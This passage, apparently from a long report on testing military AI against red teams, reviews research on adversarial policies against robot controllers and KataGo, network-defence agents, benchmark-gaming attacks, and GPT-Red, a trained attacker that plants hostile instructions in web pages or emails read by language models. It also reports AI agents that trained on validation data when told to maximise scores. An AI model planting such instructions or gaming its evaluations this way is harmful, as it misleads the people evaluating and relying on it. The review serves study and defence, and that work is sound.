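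They also attacked four public benchmarks for language models by submitting thousands of random combinations of two models and then building a final entry from the feedback. In one version, the attacker saw separate task scores for every entry that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. The final entry then came first on the reused data but not on held-out data in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when an entry set a new record. The attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions and were designed to deceive, so they show what is possible rather than what happens in ordinary development. A programme that tests 20 patches has far fewer chances to exploit its feedback. Withholding detailed results would also defeat the purpose of developmental testing.

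### Opponents, not engagements, are the sample

None of these methods helps if the tester has sampled the wrong thing. A thousand engagements against one red team are a large sample of that red team's behaviour and a sample of one from the possible opponents. If the tester draws opponents at random from an opponent pool and runs the same number of engagements against each, the variance of the average win rate is

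variance = (between-opponent variance)/(number of opponents) + (within-opponent variance)/(total engagements)

Between-opponent variance measures how much the system's true win rate differs from one opponent to another. Within-opponent variance is the luck of single engagements. Suppose that the true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across the pool. Each engagement is a win or a loss, which gives a standard deviation of about 45 points around a win rate near 70%. The standard error is the square root of the variance:

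| Test design | Between-opponent part | Within-opponent part | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 opponent, 1,000 engagements | 225 | 2 | 15.1 points |
| 10 opponents, 100 engagements each | 22.5 | 2 | 5.0 points |
| 10 opponents, 10 engagements each | 22.5 | 20 | 6.5 points |

A hundred engagements spread over ten opponents are therefore much more informative than a thousand against one. More runs against the same red team reduce only the within-opponent part, which is already negligible in the top row.

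The usual calculation hides this because it treats the 1,000 engagements as independent samples of enemy behaviour. It gives a standard error of 1.4 points, about a tenth of the true figure. A tester can't detect the mistake from the data, because results against a single opponent contain no information about how much opponents differ. The 15 points in the example are an assumption, and a programme can estimate its own figure only by testing against several opponents.

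One of the machine-learning competitions hosted on Kaggle had this problem. Contestants had to decode recordings of brain activity, and the test set held about 4,000 recordings from only seven people. The organisers also divided the data by person between the part that produced the public scores and the part that decided the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found an unusually large difference between the two sets of scores. For a tester, the red team corresponds to the person and the engagement to the recording.

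Even a well-estimated average win rate predicts performance only against an enemy who resembles a random draw from the pool of opponents. If win rates against different opponents follow a bell curve around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, the system's win rate against the hardest of ten opponents will be about 47% on average. An enemy who can choose its tactics will look for the ones that opponent uses, or for tactics outside the pool.

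### The evidence from image recognition

Two large studies in 2019 looked for the damage that the theory predicts and found surprisingly little. By then, researchers had spent almost a decade comparing image classifiers on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, often tuning their models on the same pictures they used for scoring. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) gathered new test pictures by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new pictures was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

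The cause does not seem to have been reuse of the test pictures. Recht and colleagues split the difference between the old and new scores into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning to the old pictures, and the distribution gap comes from any systematic difference between the old pictures and the new. Sampling error was only about one point. If adaptivity had caused the rest, the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, should have lost the most. They lost the least on CIFAR-10 and no more than the others on ImageNet, and the models' ranking hardly changed. More likely, the new pictures were slightly harder. When the researchers used only the easiest of their candidate pictures, they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

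The meta-analysis by Roelofs and colleagues, also from 2019, covered 120 Kaggle competitions. Contestants saw their scores on one part of the test data throughout each contest, and the organisers used another part once, for the final ranking. Even among the best entries, overfitting typically amounted to less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions mostly had very small test sets or an uneven division of the data. Overfitting can still lower an individual team's final rank. In a contest on Higgs boson data, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score and fell from first place to eighth in the final ranking, as *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) recounts.

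Later work has mostly confirmed the reassuring result for this kind of testing. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose the best of 30 settings on the test data. This inflated the scores on every benchmark, but usually by less than the normal variation between reruns, and it barely changed the ranking of the models. On the two image benchmarks, choosing on a separate validation set gave the same setting in over 40% of runs.

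Bertran and colleagues obtained a similar result with AI agents that developed models on their own. Across eight datasets, the agents received a score after each attempt, and their results held up on data they had never used. One-bit feedback worked at least as well. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

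### Does the reassurance extend to opponents that adapt?

A developer in a red-blue cycle is often closer to the second group of agents. The developer in the drone-defence example, for instance, retrained the software on recordings of the red team's flights. Such retraining is a legitimate way to repair a system, but the next test against the same flight profile measures performance on data very close to the training data. The image studies found little overfitting among researchers who mostly used test data to choose between models, which exposes a model to the test data much less than training on it does.

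Chance also affects live tests differently from image benchmarks. Image classifiers tend to get the same pictures wrong, so two similar models get similar scores on the same test set, and picking the higher one adds little error. On a range, wind, timing and operator error change from run to run. An unchanged system can score 65% one week and 75% the next, so the full nine-point error in the best-of-twenty example can occur. However, live testing has the advantage that a rerun varies these conditions again, whereas replaying a fixed set of scenarios does not.

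The larger difference is in the distribution gap. ImageNet scores dropped by more than ten points even though Recht and colleagues tried to keep everything the same. A new red team changes the conditions on purpose, and an enemy changes them in whatever way hurts the system most. A new opponent could therefore cause a much larger drop, even if reusing the old one had done no statistical damage.

A tester also can't count on the ranking staying the same against a different attacker. In the 2019 study, harder pictures lowered every classifier's accuracy by broadly similar amounts, as happens when one scale of ability accounts for most of the results. In the three-route contest, however, the best defence becomes one of the worst when the attacker changes route. The 2019 findings are therefore a reasonable guide to patches that help against every attacker, but not to patches that only move coverage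 from some attacks to others.

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to make the test adapt by alternating between training a model and collecting new examples chosen to defeat it. This is close to a red team that revises its tactics after every patch. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that progress under this scheme can stall after a few rounds. Replacing a fixed red team with an adaptive one removes a source of misleading scores, but the system may still stop improving.

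## Experiments: patched systems facing freshly trained attackers

Some experiments closely follow the red-blue cycle, then add a test that is not possible on a live range. Researchers harden a system against a known attacker, freeze it, and train a new attacker solely to beat it. The damage the new attacker does is a lower bound on how exploitable the system is. In simulated robot contests and in the board game Go, the hardened systems mostly beat the attackers they had trained against but lost heavily to new ones.

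### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked software that controls simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Other researchers had trained the players by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. They could play against the runner as often as they liked but had no access to its inner workings.

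Freezing the runner simplifies the attacker's problem because a runner that no longer learns is just part of the environment. An ordinary training method can then be used to search for something close to a best response.

The new blocker won about 87% of its games, compared with 48% for a normal blocker, although it never stood up. It collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. Researchers call such a strategy an adversarial policy, one trained to make a particular system fail, however well or badly it plays the game. Unusual behaviour alone was not enough to win, since a blocker that did nothing or moved at random won less than 1% of the time.

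To find out how the adversarial blocker beat the runner, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversarial blocker, but it lost 78% of its games against the normal blocker, more than it had lost when it could see. Which runner is better therefore depends on the blocker, even in a contest where one would expect the stronger athlete to win.

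Gleave and colleagues then patched the runner in two ways. In single training, it played only against the adversarial blocker, while in dual training, each game randomly used either that blocker or a normal one. Both patches cut the adversarial blocker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. But with single training, the runner lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. Dual training preserved more of that ability, although the normal blocker's win rate still rose by nine points, to 57%.

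When the researchers repeated the attack, the new blockers beat the patched runners at least as often as the first blocker had beaten the original runner. A patched runner won about 90% of its games against the blocker it had practised on and at most about 13% against the new one, an opponent gap of at least 77 points. Dual training did not prevent this, because the runner still practised against only two opponents, a normal blocker and one adversarial blocker.

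The patches stopped the new blockers from winning by confusing the runner from a distance, so the blockers lay on the ground and tripped it instead. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that many more rounds of retraining might eventually protect against a range of attackers, but their experiment stopped after one further round of attack.

### KataGo's hand-built training positions

Go is a better test of that hope, because the best programs are far stronger than any person. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an attack on KataGo, a leading open-source program. The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it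 is too late to save it. The attacker is otherwise so weak that it loses to amateurs.

KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move, measured in visits, or roughly the number of positions it examines. With 64 visits per move, its recent versions play better than any human. The original ring attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 72% when it used ten million.

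From December 2022, KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more examples. These were ordinary patches to a program in public use, which makes the case unusually close to a real development programme. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed the sequence and trained new attackers as the patched versions appeared:

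| KataGo version | Time spent training on attack positions | Win rate of a ring attacker trained for that version, at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 97% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 47% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65% |
| May 2024 | About 17 months | 75% |

The first two results come from the earlier work on the ring attack. The attackers differ in how long and how skilfully they were trained, so the rise from 47% to 75% does not mean KataGo was getting worse.

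Tseng and colleagues also found a quite different weakness in the December 2023 version. Their "gift" attacker led KataGo to give away two stones, then used the rule against repeating a position to stop it from taking a stone back. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits, but was much less effective when KataGo searched further.

In February 2024 the developer added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May the ring attacker's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker, which had won 91% of its games, lost all 200. Both patches had worked almost completely against the attackers used in development. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older ring attacker further against the May version. It learned to build a larger, more elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

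That extra training took 293 GPU-days, where one GPU-day is a day of computation on a V100, a graphics chip widely used in machine learning. KataGo had used about 41,500 GPU-days by then.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The developer had to balance robustness against KataGo's general strength, and used few attack positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more determined defence of their own, called iterated adversarial training. They began with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original ring attacker, and alternated two steps:

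1. Retrain the defender, with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.
2. Freeze the defender and train the attacker further, until it wins most games or the computing allowance runs out.

They did this nine times. The defender's training data still included games from every earlier round, to guard against the forgetting that occurred in single training. Each defender could beat the latest attacker and all the previous ones. The final defender lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained on, if it could search a little before each move.

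The ninth attacker, which no defender had trained on, won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The opponent gap at 4,096 visits was more than 50 points after nine full cycles.

An attacker produced by the same sequence might have had an unfair advantage, because it had met all the earlier defenders. So the researchers also trained two attackers that had never played any of them. One started from an early, half-trained version of the original attacker, before it had discovered rings, and the other from the finished version:

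| Attacker facing the final defender | Training, including the attacker it was built from | Share of the defender's training | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate attacker, from the half-trained version | 1,401 GPU-days | 5% | 81% | 4% |
| Separate attacker, from the finished version | 2,434 GPU-days | 9% | 91% | 5% |

Both attackers used rings again. They searched slightly further than the defender did at 512 visits, so the extra search alone might have explained their wins. To test this, Tseng and colleagues cut the attackers' search to 64 visits, and the attackers still won more than half their games.

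A failed attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. In rounds five, six and eight, the new attacker did poorly against any defender that searched even 16 positions per move. A programme that had stopped after one of those rounds would have reported that its system was now robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three of those defenders, even when they searched many positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think the weak attackers' training had got stuck refining the first mediocre method it found. A human red team could also get stuck in this way.

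### What an attack costs

Because every defence they tried eventually failed, Tseng and colleagues suggest asking how much a successful attack costs. They define attacker cost as the least computing needed to train an attacker that reaches a chosen win rate, while using no more computing per move than the defender. Comparing this with the defender's own training gives a figure without units:

relative attacker cost = attacker's training ÷ defender's training

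The training an attacker needs to reach a 50% win rate cannot exceed 100% of the defender's training, because the attacker could repeat that training in full and produce an equal player. A low percentage means the system has a weakness that takes much less training to find than general skill takes to acquire.

Any successful attack gives only an upper limit on the effort needed to attack a system, since someone may later find an easier method. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches directly for game situations that a system handles badly and needs no trained attacker.

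Training the original ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 10% of the compute used to train KataGo at the time. Training the ninth attacker took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the compute used to train the final defender, and it won less often. By that comparison, the nine rounds more than tripled the compute needed for a strong attack.

The improvement appeared only when the defender used a lot of search. At 256 visits, one of the separate attackers was winning over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the unpatched KataGo. At 4,096 visits, the same attacker stalled at a 4% win rate after 1,401 GPU-days. The researchers describe the defender as "easily attacked until it uses high amounts of search" on their project page, *Iterated adversarial training*.

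This is a partial success, and it may not last. The original attacker also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that worked at high search. The ninth attacker never trained against a defender using more than 512 visits, yet it kept winning when the defender used 65,536. A tester therefore can't conclude from one stalled attack that the next would stall too.

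The percentages also depend on which compute counts as the defender's. The 28,296 GPU-days assigned to the final defender include KataGo's original training and the training of all the attackers it practised against. Retraining the defender itself took only 282 GPU-days across the nine rounds, and even the separate attacker that needed the least compute took five times that. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as retraining the defender, so most of the compute in those rounds went to finding new attacks rather than fixing known ones.

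### Why the patches did not carry over

Tseng and colleagues attribute the defences' failures to poor generalisation and too little variety in training. Nearly all the attacks that worked reliably used a ring, varying its size, its position and, above all, the shape of the small group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can respond each time by capturing the inner group before the ring is captured. The researchers estimate that an amateur could do this virtually 100% of the time. KataGo learned to answer each variation it had practised but did not learn the general rule.

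The final defender's failure is closer to a gap in training than to a trade-off, because it had no useful experience of the next variation. Learning to play better against rings need not make a program worse at the rest of Go, and the defender was only slightly weaker than the original KataGo in normal games, losing 66% of them at 4,096 visits. The runner that forgot how to face a normal blocker is a clearer case of a trade-off.

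Self-play gives a program little variety, because its opponent always has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way. If neither side can exploit a ring, rings seldom decide a game and neither side learns about them. The nine attackers added less variety than one might expect from nine, because each began as a copy of the one before. Tseng and colleagues still think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust Go program, since any fixed attack is easy to defend against, but they did not have the resources to test this.

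They also tested whether the weakness came instead from convolutional networks, which most Go programs use. These networks build up a view of the board from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suggested that one might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local test that fails on large rings. The researchers trained a new program using a transformer, a type of network that can compare distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of a top professional, but a ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network can't be the whole cause. Even the original attacker, which had never played the new program, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

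The convolutional design may still be part of the cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers in one program. They played the original ring attacker from 24 positions in which a ring had already begun to form. The attacker succeeded in 70% of games against a purely convolutional program and in 24% against the mixed one, which had no training on attacks. But the attacker had been built to beat a different program, and the first patched versions of KataGo had also done well against it.

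### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments in other games mostly gave similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in the war game StarCraft II and other settings, carried out by several extra agents that nominally belong to neither side. Retraining the victim helped only while the number of attacking agents stayed the same. When the researchers changed that number and retrained the attackers, the victim's robustness collapsed. This is a concern for military testers because the number of attackers is one of the easiest things for an enemy to vary.

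*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) reports a partly contrary result. Systems trained with its methods kept high scores when new attackers trained against them. The games were small, and they were not zero-sum, so an attacker could make both sides fail by refusing to play. The method rules out such self-sabotage, so the high scores apply only to attackers that still pursue their own interests. Every system scored zero under the older kind of attack, which allows sabotage. The study does show that a fresh adversary need not always win, at least when researchers can limit what it may do.

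The largest recent defence comes from language models. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained to plant hostile instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. It trained against many models at once while they learned to resist it. OpenAI then used the attacker's attempts in training GPT-5.6. In a test on scenarios kept out of training, where the attacker could query the model and refine each attempt, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded. The rate had fallen with each new model.

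This is much better than anything achieved in Go, but the two tests are not equivalent. The scenarios were new, but the attacker was the same one whose attacks had helped to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI had trained the attacker against models up to GPT-5.5 and did not retrain it against GPT-5.6 for this test. In a red-blue cycle, this would be like testing a patched system against the same red team on a new range. GPT-5.6 also resisted a collection of attacks written by people, which is better evidence that it can resist other opponents, although those attacks were written against earlier models. Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved".

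They also found that the red team can overfit. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn became good mainly at beating that defender, and tended to settle on a narrow set of methods. A red team that meets only one blue system may therefore be less useful for testing the next one.

Since the 2024 tests, KataGo's training site has announced strong new networks, in March and April 2026. Each is either larger than the last version that Tseng and colleagues attacked or trained by a newer method. The site rates networks by having them play one another, which measures ordinary strength well but would not reveal a weakness that all the networks share. Whether the new networks still misjudge rings is an open question, and answering it would require training new attackers against them.

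Developers can currently patch a system reliably against an attack they have seen, and can sometimes make the next attack harder to mount. None of these studies shows a defence that withstood an unrestricted, freshly trained attacker in a contest as complex as Go.

### How much applies to weapons

The attackers in these experiments had access that an enemy rarely gets. The blocker could play against the frozen runner as often as its trainers wanted. The Go attackers could also feed any position into KataGo's network and read its output. An enemy facing an air-defence system sees only what the system does in real engagements, unless the enemy captures one, steals the software or buys the same product.

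Limited access does not rule out an attack, because some weaknesses carry over between similar systems. The ninth attacker had never played KataGo's December 2023 version, yet it won 66% of games against it at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. Other attackers hardly transferred. The one trained against the December version won 5% of games against the final defender, and the gift attacker never won against the 2022 version of KataGo. An enemy that practises on a stand-in for the real weapon may gain a great deal or nothing, and it cannot easily know which until it tries the attack on the real one.

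The number of practice games is a more serious obstacle. If a blocking game lasted 500 time steps, 20 million steps would amount to 40,000 games. Russia launched about 1,500 jet drones at Ukraine in July 2026, and at that rate 40,000 flights would take more than two years. An air force would therefore have to train the attacker in a simulator rather than by trial and error in the field, and the attacker would be only as good as the simulator's model of the defence.

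But an enemy needs far fewer attempts to exploit a known weakness than to discover one. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of Tseng's co-authors, studied the attackers' games and then played against the programs without computer help. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits on the third attempt with the large-ring method. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with a narrower ring attack at 512 visits, and failed with the gift attack at 256 visits and above. An enemy could easily make two or three dozen flights. Knowledge of a weakness could therefore spread quickly if it leaked from a test report or one operator stumbled on it, even if finding the weakness from scratch would be impractical.

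Physical limits also help the defender. In a sumo contest between the simulated robots, a player that falls over loses at once, so the attacker couldn't win by collapsing. It learned to kneel instead, which worked well against one opponent but won only 62% and 45% of games against two others, fewer than normal players did. With four-legged robots, whose position takes fewer numbers to describe, the attack was much weaker still. Gleave and colleagues conclude that a system is more vulnerable when the attacker controls more of what it observes. A drone can change its height, speed and timing, but it can't take arbitrary shapes, and the attacker loses an aircraft in every failed experiment.

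Tight limits on the attacker don't guarantee a robust defense, though. KataGo still lost at Go, where a player can place only one stone per turn on a fixed board. A real enemy can also do things that a game forbids, such as replacing a drone's radio link with a cable.

Two features of weapons make defense harder. Extra search gave KataGo most of its added protection, but search takes time. The Ukrainian crew with five or six seconds to stop a low-flying drone could not wait for a system to examine a hundred times as many possibilities. Gleave and colleagues also point out that developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a version and then freeze it, to prevent retraining from introducing new faults. An enemy then faces an unchanging system for as long as that version stays in service.

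Researchers have tested the robot-control defences listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) almost entirely in simulators, and have tested many of these defences in the same simulator that Gleave and colleagues used.

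## Experiments: training against one opponent or many

The attackers that beat KataGo were trained only to beat it. Researchers can run a milder experiment by training a system on some opponents and then testing it on others that nobody has tuned to beat it. This is closer to what happens when a second red team arrives at a test range.

### Robot air hockey

The cleanest result comes from two robot arms playing air hockey in simulation. For a 2023 competition, organisers at the Technical University of Darmstadt supplied a simulated table and a baseline player for entrants to practise against. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) trained one agent against the baseline only and another by self-play against a pool of up to 25 opponents, mostly saved copies of learning agents. Both agents used the same learning method and settings, and each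 had one training run.

| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline-trained agent against the baseline | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the baseline | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Baseline-trained agent against the self-play agent | 0.7 to 14.3 |

A tester who tested only against the baseline would have chosen the wrong agent. Over 20 matches, the baseline-trained agent beat the baseline by 14.4 goals a match, and the self-play agent beat it by 5.9. When the two agents played each other, the baseline-trained agent lost by 13.6.

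The baseline lost to the self-play agent by only 5.9 goals, so the baseline-trained agent did much worse than the weak opponent it had learned to beat heavily. The self-play agent's strength alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The baseline-trained agent had probably picked up habits that worked against the baseline but led it to concede goals against anyone better. Orsula describes one such habit in other agents. When goals scored and conceded counted equally, they kept the mallet near the middle of the table to intercept the puck early, which let in goals, especially against new opponents.

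The learning method builds an internal model of the game and practises on sequences the model generates. Orsula expected the randomness in those sequences to prepare the agent for unfamiliar styles of play, but concluded from the 14.3 to 0.7 defeat that it does not. A model built from games against a single opponent can only generate games against similar opponents.

### A simulated network and its two attackers

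Several of these cross-tests come from network defence, partly because researchers in that field share the same simulators. The best known is CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2, one of a series of public contests run by a defence-research partnership of five allied countries. The blue system is a program that defends a simulated network of 13 machines, divided into a subnet for ordinary users, a subnet of company servers and an operational subnet containing the server that the attacker wants to disrupt.

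The attacker starts with control of one user's computer. To spread, it scans a subnet for machines, scans a machine for services it can attack, breaks in through one of them and then gives itself administrator rights. The defender sees only partial signs of this activity. On each turn, the defender can inspect a machine, stop a malicious program, restore a machine from a clean copy or set up a decoy service.

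The defender's score starts at zero and can only fall. On each turn, the defender loses 0.1 points for every ordinary machine the attacker controls and 1 point for every server. It also loses 1 point each time it restores a machine, because this interrupts someone's work, and 10 points each time the attacker disrupts the operational server. Good defenders lose about 15 points in a 100-turn game. A defender that lost the operational server at the start and never recovered it would lose about 1,000.

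CAGE 2 comes with two scripted attackers, neither of which learns:

- **B-line** knows the layout of the network and takes the quickest route to the operational server, with little variation.
- **Meander** knows nothing about the layout and searches each subnet thoroughly before moving to the next.

The clearest cross-test used the earlier CAGE Challenge 1, which has the same attackers and also 13 machines. Foley and Highnam (2024), in *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a separate defender against each attacker until its score stopped improving, then tested both defenders against both attackers. They also trained a controller that monitors the attack and selects which defender acts on each turn.

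| Defender | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Trained on Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Controller choosing between them | −11.01 | −5.84 |
| Random choice between them | −41.68 | −33.52 |

These scores are penalty points, not win rates, so the opponent gap is also in points. It is about 50 for the defender trained on B-line and 31 for the one trained on Meander. Comparing defenders against the same attacker is fairer, because one attacker may be harder to stop than the other. Training on the wrong attacker added 54 penalty points against Meander and 28 against B-line.

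Foley and Highnam attribute the difference to how general each attack is. B-line is the more efficient attacker, but a defender that trains against it encounters only one route through the network. Meander takes longer but visits the whole network. An efficient red team may therefore be a poor opponent to train against, at least if it always attacks in the same way.

The controller recovered almost all the loss and did about as well as a version given the attacker's identity. But choosing between the defenders at random did slightly worse against B-line than using the wrong specialist throughout. The controller's advantage therefore came from recognising the attacker, which it could do because it had trained on both attackers.

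### When the attacker is new to the controller

One of the top two entries in CAGE 2, from Cardiff University, used a similar design, with a specialist for each scripted attacker and a hand-written rule for choosing which specialist to use. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) tested it against "sleepy" versions of B-line and Meander. These make the same moves as the originals but have a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn.

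A sleepy attacker is weaker than the original because the defender has about twice as long to respond. But in the worst case, the Cardiff entry's penalty rose by 1,982%, to about 21 times its former size. When Meander slowed down, the rule selected the specialist for B-line, which did badly. This failure against a weaker opponent is strong evidence of opponent overfitting.

King and colleagues trained their own agent against both attackers, picking one at random for each game. The agent had no separate specialists, so it could not choose the wrong one. It lost about half as many points to sleepy B-line as to the original B-line, as one would hope, since the sleepy version is active only half the time. Against sleepy Meander it did about as well as before, or slightly better.

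### Defenders that largely hold up

Training against a mixture of attackers may not always be necessary. Ramamurthy and Dhir (2025), in *General Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense*, repeated the cross-test in CAGE 2 with agents that represent the network as a graph. They trained one agent against each of the two scripted attackers and tested it against the other. The agent trained on Meander scored −15.93 against B-line, and the agent trained on B-line scored −20.76 against Meander.

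They do not give the retrained agents' scores against their training attackers, so the exact opponent gap is unknown. For comparison, the Cardiff entry, which had trained on both B-line and Meander, scored −13.23 and −16.28 against them in the same study. The graph-based agents were therefore only 2.7 and 4.5 points behind a strong specialist, whereas the equivalent losses in CAGE 1 were 28 and 54.

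One likely reason is how each agent receives information. Foley and Highnam's defenders read the network as a string of 52 bits, four for each machine, always in the same order. The format doesn't indicate that each group of four bits describes the same kind of thing, so the defender has to learn about each machine separately. A defender that trains against B-line therefore gets no practice protecting machines that B-line never visits.

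In a graph, every machine is a node with a few properties, such as whether an attacker has scanned or compromised it, and links show which machines can communicate. The agent applies the same calculation to every node, so what it learns from defending one server carries over to similar servers elsewhere, including ones the training attacker never touched.

Ramamurthy and Dhir shuffled the order in which the machines appeared but kept the attackers the same. Against B-line, the Cardiff entry's score fell from −13.23 to −699.13. A graph-based agent's score did not change, because the order of the machines does not affect its calculation.

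However, that agent scored −41.78, much worse than the Cardiff entry did before the shuffle. It was a different version of the graph-based design and had trained on both attackers, yet it did worse against B-line than the version that had trained only on Meander. Differences between designs can evidently outweigh the effect of the training opponents, so one pair of good cross-test scores is weak evidence that graph-based designs solve the problem.

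The experiments by King and colleagues give another reason for doubt. The agent that coped with the sleepy attackers used a graph, but its final stage still put the machines in a fixed order. When the researchers renumbered every machine, the agent scored about −1,951, hardly better than choosing actions at random, so its success against the sleepy attackers can't have come from treating all machines alike. Training on both original attackers is a more plausible cause. Graph-based agents trained on only one attacker did about as well against the other attacker as an older agent that didn't use a graph.

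Training on both attackers did not obviously hurt performance, either. King and colleagues found that an agent trained only on Meander did slightly worse against Meander than the agent trained on both. In air hockey, by contrast, the agent with varied training beat the baseline by far fewer goals than the specialist did. Whether varied training hurts performance against a familiar opponent seems to depend on how much of the skill is common to all opponents.

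### New routes and new targets

B-line, Meander and their sleepy versions all try to disrupt the same server, so these tests vary the attacker's route and speed but not its goal. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) varied the goal as well in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*. They added three important servers to a version of CAGE 2 but left them out of the ordinary score, so a defender had no incentive to protect them unless it received an extra reward for doing so. They trained five defenders from different random starts in each condition.

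Against an attacker that wandered through the network looking for the three new servers, an ordinary defender scored 0.61 on a measure of damage to them. An extra reward for protecting all three cut the score to 0.01. The improvement carried over to a version of B-line that went straight for the same servers and that no defender had faced in training. Against this attacker, the extra reward cut the score from 0.63 to zero.

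The defenders with the extra reward did worse when the target changed. Against an attacker that ignored the new servers and went for the original operational one, they lost 955 points, compared with 729 for the ordinary defenders. A defender has only one action per turn, so guarding one server leaves less time for the others, as in the three-route air defence. A red team that varies its approach but always attacks the same asset would not reveal this trade-off.

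### Training against several opponents at once

*Robust Opponent Modeling via Adversarial Ensemble Reinforcement Learning in Asymmetric Imperfect-Information Games* (Shen, 2019) compared training against one opponent with training against an ensemble, a group of opponents that the system faces in turn. The game involves a guard and a visitor who may be a friend or an enemy. The guard earns 10 points for catching an enemy before it reaches a river but loses 20 for catching a friend. An enemy can run straight for its own base or head for the friends' base first and change course at the last moment.

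To vary behavior within the ensemble, Shen trained four opponents with different discount factors, which set how much weight a learner gives later rewards. The lowest produces an opponent that tends to run straight for home, and the highest produces one that can sustain a long bluff. After training, Shen froze the guard and trained a new opponent against it, much as in the experiments with KataGo and the simulated robots.

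| Guard's training opponents | Average score in training | Average score against a new opponent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One opponent | −11.8 | −16.5 | 4.7 |
| Ensemble | −15.0 | −15.6 | 0.6 |
| Ensemble adjusted during training | −13.2 | −14.4 | 1.2 |

The guard trained against one opponent scored best in training and worst afterwards. The plain ensemble's guard saw almost no drop in score after training, but partly because its training score was so low. The adjusted ensemble's guard had a slightly larger drop but a better final score, which is what matters in use.

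The program adjusts the ensemble by repeatedly adding, removing or swapping an opponent. After each change, it trains a new opponent against the guard to measure the guard's vulnerability, and it usually keeps changes that help. It also penalizes each extra opponent because each one takes computing time. The final test used the same kind of newly trained opponent, so the adjusted ensemble had an advantage that it might not have against an enemy from another source.

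One of Shen's guards trained against a single opponent and then did much worse than in training when it faced a new one, even though both opponents had the same discount factor. Opponents trained the same way can play differently because learning involves chance. By analogy, a second red team with the same equipment and doctrine might expose weaknesses that the first had missed, though people who share a doctrine may also share its blind spots.

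### Strategies written by language models

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment with ten opponents, five of them unseen. Teams of three robot boats played capture the flag, using strategies that a language model wrote as ordinary computer programs. In each of 400 rounds, the model received a promising program with its results against each opponent and rewrote it, and the system then tested the new version.

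This is close to a red-blue cycle, with the language model as the developer. Two existing methods, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, tested every version against a fixed set of opponents. The researchers' own method added each new champion to the opponent pool, so later versions also had to beat earlier winners. All the methods started from the same four hand-written programs, which also served as training opponents, along with one built into the game.

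The table gives average win rates over three runs, with 20 games against each opponent:

| Language model | Method | Training opponents | Unseen opponents | Opponent gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
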